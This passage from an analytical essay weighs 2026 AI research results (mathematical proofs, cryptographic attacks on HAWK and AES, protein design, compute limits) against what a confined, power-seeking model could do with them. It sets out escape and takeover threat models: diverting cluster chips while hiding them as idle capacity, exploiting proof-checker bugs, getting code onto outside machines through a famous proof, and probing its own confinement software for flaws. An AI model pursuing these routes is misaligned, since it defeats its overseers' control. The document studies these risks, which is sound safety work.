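A few months earlier, an employee at Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the function's relevant zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from the 41.6% mathematicians had proved before. Anthropic's internal models and budgets are private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the later success came from a better model, more compute or Alpöge's idea.

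Work on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, from quantum computing theory, needed less guidance from a human expert. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer. After T reads, the probability that the quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits of the data. According to the conjecture, if the value of such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit substantially influences it. An ordinary computer can read that bit, look for the next influential one, and continue until the answer hardly varies.

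*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), by the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. The proof draws on earlier work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Four researchers at Stanford and MIT have since gone through the proof and written an explanation for experts. Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he doesn't know how much PSI's system added to what the model could do alone.

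The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture had been open since 2008 and was solved in three days, but models may not be able to solve every problem of this kind that quickly. The conjecture was not among the 706 significant results that OpenAI released at once in October, although Aaronson assumes that the company had tried it. People also hear far more about successful runs than failed ones.

Automatic checking depends on the checker, too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's core and other proof checkers, as AI became very good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one try without being asked. Breitner built a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann proof. A model alone on a cluster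 could also build such tools, so checker bugs probably wouldn't hold it back for long.

### Ciphers and seeds

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seed numbers behind them without explaining where they came from, so some people suspected a hidden weakness. The usual story was that an NSA employee had made the seeds from a joke phrase.

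In October 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude where the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves came from, without mentioning that story. Claude found the answer in under 30 minutes, according to Faridi (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer, confirmed it by reimplementing the procedure (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026), though one rule for choosing among the candidate seeds remains unexplained.

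This success depended little on raw computing power. A seed is 160 bits long, so nobody could find its origin by blind guessing. But two years contain only about 63 million seconds, and an ordinary computer can try them all once somebody has thought of the right generator. Claude could check its guess against the published seeds without asking anyone.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find a way to weaken it (Constantin, *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, 2026). The model did most of the research, while a person gave direction and verified the results, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026).

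At $2.50 per chip-hour, $100,000 would rent 40,000 chip-hours. A model that had diverted 10,000 chips could do that much computation in four hours, enough for six such projects a day. The model would still need to know which projects were worth trying, and some of the 60 hours was probably spent on steps that had to be done in sequence.

Constantin describes HAWK's key strength as cut in half. The cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, gives a less dramatic figure for HAWK-512, one of the proposed versions. The attack lowers its security from a target of 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to as little as 81. The range matters a great deal, because an attack on a system with n bits of security takes about 2ⁿ steps. A million H100s can do about 2 × 10²¹ basic operations a second. If each step took a single operation, the cluster would need

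- 5 billion years at 128 bits
- 5,200 years at 108 bits
- 20 minutes at 81 bits

Real steps take many operations and often a lot of memory, so all three times are much too short. But the comparison illustrates how a better idea can save more time than adding chips could. Going from 128 bits to 108 shortens the computation as much as making the cluster a million times larger.

Mythos also found an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds and runs 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks on those seven. It works only if the victim encrypts an impractically large number of messages chosen by the attacker, so even a perfect attack of this kind would need a cooperative or careless victim outside the lab. Aumasson thinks the more significant finding may be that Mythos found nothing stronger, and nothing at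 all against the full cipher. Some problems whose solutions a computer can check may have no solution.

### Proteins and drugs

In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI describes general-purpose models that designed new proteins using reasoning and code. Specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose candidates. Computation alone can't show that a protein works, so the designs needed laboratory tests. Tests of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. OpenAI put the overall success rate at 11% (UA.News, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, 2026).

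At an 11% success rate, a laboratory has to test about nine designs for each one that binds. If the designs succeed or fail independently, testing 26 gives a 95% chance of at least one success. Older methods require far more testing, often screening millions of candidates or more. But the models presumably could not predict which designs would fail, since those designs would otherwise have been excluded before testing.

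Without a laboratory, a model would have to rely on untested designs. A plan that needed three different proteins to bind at the first attempt would have about a 0.1% chance of success (0.11³), and even a protein that binds may do nothing useful.

The wait is longer for medicines. Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. The company took about 18 months to get from a target in the body to a candidate drug, and had the candidate by early 2021. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), it announced that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial had received the drug on 9 September 2026, and said this was the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

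That is about a decade from start to finish. Even if the AI had designed the drug instantly, patients would still have waited more than eight years. Lungs scar slowly, so a trial has to last long enough for treated and untreated patients to differ.

A model seeking power wouldn't need a regulator's approval, so these years overstate the delay it would face. It might also care less about side effects. But it would still have to get somebody to make the product and then find out whether it worked. A disconnected model can't do either of these things.

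### Forecasts

Forecasting seems a natural strength for a mind with unlimited time to think. For many systems, though, chaos theory puts a limit on how far ahead anyone can see. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so an initial error δ becomes about δe^(λt) after a time t. Setting this equal to the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here T is how long the forecast stays useful, δ is the error in the initial measurement, and Δ is the largest error the user can tolerate. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the rate at which errors grow.

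If errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 per day. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely then adds ln 1,000 ÷ 0.35, or about 20 days, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds only about 40.

Computing power doesn't appear in the formula. A faster computer finishes the calculation sooner and can make better use of the measurements it has, but it can't reduce the error in them. A disconnected model is worse off than an ordinary forecaster, because it gets no new measurements. If its data are ten days old, ten days of T have already passed.

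The research group AI Impacts used this kind of argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023). It proposed that some tasks, including long-range prediction of a human brain, have a ceiling that no intelligence can pass. In a companion piece on pinball, Jeffrey Heninger calculated that errors grow about fivefold with each bounce, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the discs on the table after about 12 bounces.

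The usual reply is that an agent can steer a system without predicting it far ahead. A pinball player can't foresee the thirteenth bounce but can still hit the ball when it comes down. If errors double every two days and someone corrects the course daily, each error grows by only about 41% before the next correction. Influencing people often works this way, because a persuader can watch how someone responds and adjust without knowing what they will think next month.

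This seems right for a model with a live connection, but steering requires receiving information and sending corrections, and an isolated model can do neither. A model that could send only one message would have to put its whole plan in it, though it could use its compute to write instructions for different outcomes. With three possible outcomes at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 sequences, and 500 words on each would take up less than 200 megabytes. Twenty steps would produce about 3.5 billion sequences and 10 terabytes of instructions. The plan would also fail at the first outcome the model hadn't thought of.

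Claude and expert forecasters both underestimated the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone who had seen Alpöge's files could have made a better forecast. According to Mowshowitz, when Claude was asked how likely a proof was within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Its biggest mistake, which it later recognised, was failing to treat the question as a sign that somebody might already have a proof. Williams notes that the forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem, one of a group of famous problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year.

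### Research on the cluster itself

AI research is experimental, but its experiments run on the cluster. A model can propose a change to how models learn, write the code, train a small model with the change and measure the result, all without communicating outside the lab. A confined model could therefore make itself or a successor more capable, though it couldn't build a drug company by computation alone.

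Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything it can definitely test, including improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which can't be used in weapons yet but comes from a process that could make it usable. Williams instead considers the possibility that the skills needed for the proof don't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that a model with those skills might still struggle to plan a wedding.

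Williams's second possibility, even if correct, is less reassuring about AI research than about weddings, because much of AI research is mathematics and coding. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that models usually match or beat skilled humans on its coding and optimisation tasks. The harder parts of AI research for models are probably choosing which problems matter and judging qualities that no automatic test measures.

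A recent theorem concerns matrix multiplication, the operation that AI chips spend most of their time on. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, where ω is the best possible exponent. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3, and Volker Strassen reduced it to about 2.81 in the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI's models have now shown that ω is exactly 9/4. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n³ is a thousand times n^(9/4).

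The theorem doesn't mean a cluster could run a thousand times faster, because the exponent leaves out constant factors. Those factors made earlier methods with low exponents slower than ordinary ones for any matrix that fits in a computer. The theorem also proves that no method can have an exponent below 9/4.

The main dispute is whether a fixed supply of chips would slow self-improvement. If the model used all 100,000 H100s from the earlier calculation for training experiments, at 40% of their specified speed, the chips would do about 7 × 10²⁴ operations a day.

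| Operations per experiment | How many the chips could run |
|---|---|
| 10²² | About 680 a day |
| 10²⁴ | About 7 a day |
| 10²⁶ | One every 15 days |
| 10²⁷ | One every five months |

A lab can therefore run many small experiments but few large ones. The optimists expect a capable model to learn most of what it needs from small experiments and to choose them better than people do. The sceptics reply that many improvements that work at a small scale fail at a large one, and that only a large run can show which. Chips running experiments also can't be used for the model's own reasoning.

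Economists describe this trade-off with the formula

R = [½L^ρ + ½K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where R is the pace of research, L is the amount of thinking, K is the compute available for experiments, and ρ reflects how easily one can replace the other. All three quantities start at 1. The ease of replacement is usually expressed as σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If σ is below 1, unlimited thinking with a fixed K speeds research up by at most 2^(−1/ρ). This limit is twofold when σ is 0.5, about fivefold at 0.7 and 32-fold at 0.83. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

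Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model gave an estimate of about 2.6, which would mean that thinking can easily replace compute. The other, which accounted for the growing size of the largest experiments, gave an estimate near zero, which would make extra thinking almost useless without more chips. Data from four companies over ten years is not enough to tell which estimate is right.

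Forecasters have had to rely more on judgement. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated that once AI had fully automated AI research, there would be about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

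Estimates from 2026 still differ widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it had advanced so fast in mathematics. Later that month, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

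How much a model can achieve depends heavily on its share of the cluster. With 10,000 chips, which might pass for idle capacity, a model could run an experiment of 10²⁴ operations every day and a half, but one of 10²⁷ operations would take four years. So a hidden model could probably refine its methods but not train a leading successor from scratch. If it had authority over the research programme, it could use far more of the cluster, but staff would expect to see the results.

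### What a result is worth inside

A model that can't send anything out could use better AI immediately, while most of the other achievements of 2026 would be useless to it. If it learned to do the same work with a tenth of the computation, it could do 600,000 worker-years of thinking a day instead of 60,000.

The attack on HAWK is an extreme case, since nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Breaking a cipher that banks rely on would be much more serious, but a model could profit from it only by collecting the banks' encrypted messages or getting a forged signature to somebody outside the lab, and an isolated model could do neither.

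The discovery about the elliptic-curve seeds gives no power even to someone with an internet connection. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) says it ends years of speculation and that readers don't need to do anything differently. PSI's theorem rules out a kind of quantum speed-up that, as Aaronson points out, most experts already didn't believe in.

A proof of a famous theorem is different because people want it. The Riemann hypothesis carries a million-dollar prize, but the money would go to a person and would rent 10,000 chips for less than two days. What people do with the proof would matter more. Within a day of the announcement, dozens of people had compiled 17 million lines of mostly machine-written code on their own computers. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their proof checkers on an inert export, so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't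 affect the result. Nobody has reported finding such code. Still, solving a famous problem would be one of the best ways for a model to get its output onto many outside computers.

A flaw in the software that confines the model would be even more useful to it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software its testers pointed it at. If a model had a copy of the software confining it, it could look for flaws and test them inside the cluster, as it does with proofs. Such a flaw might let the model escape through computation alone, provided the cluster still had a physical connection to the outside that it could use.
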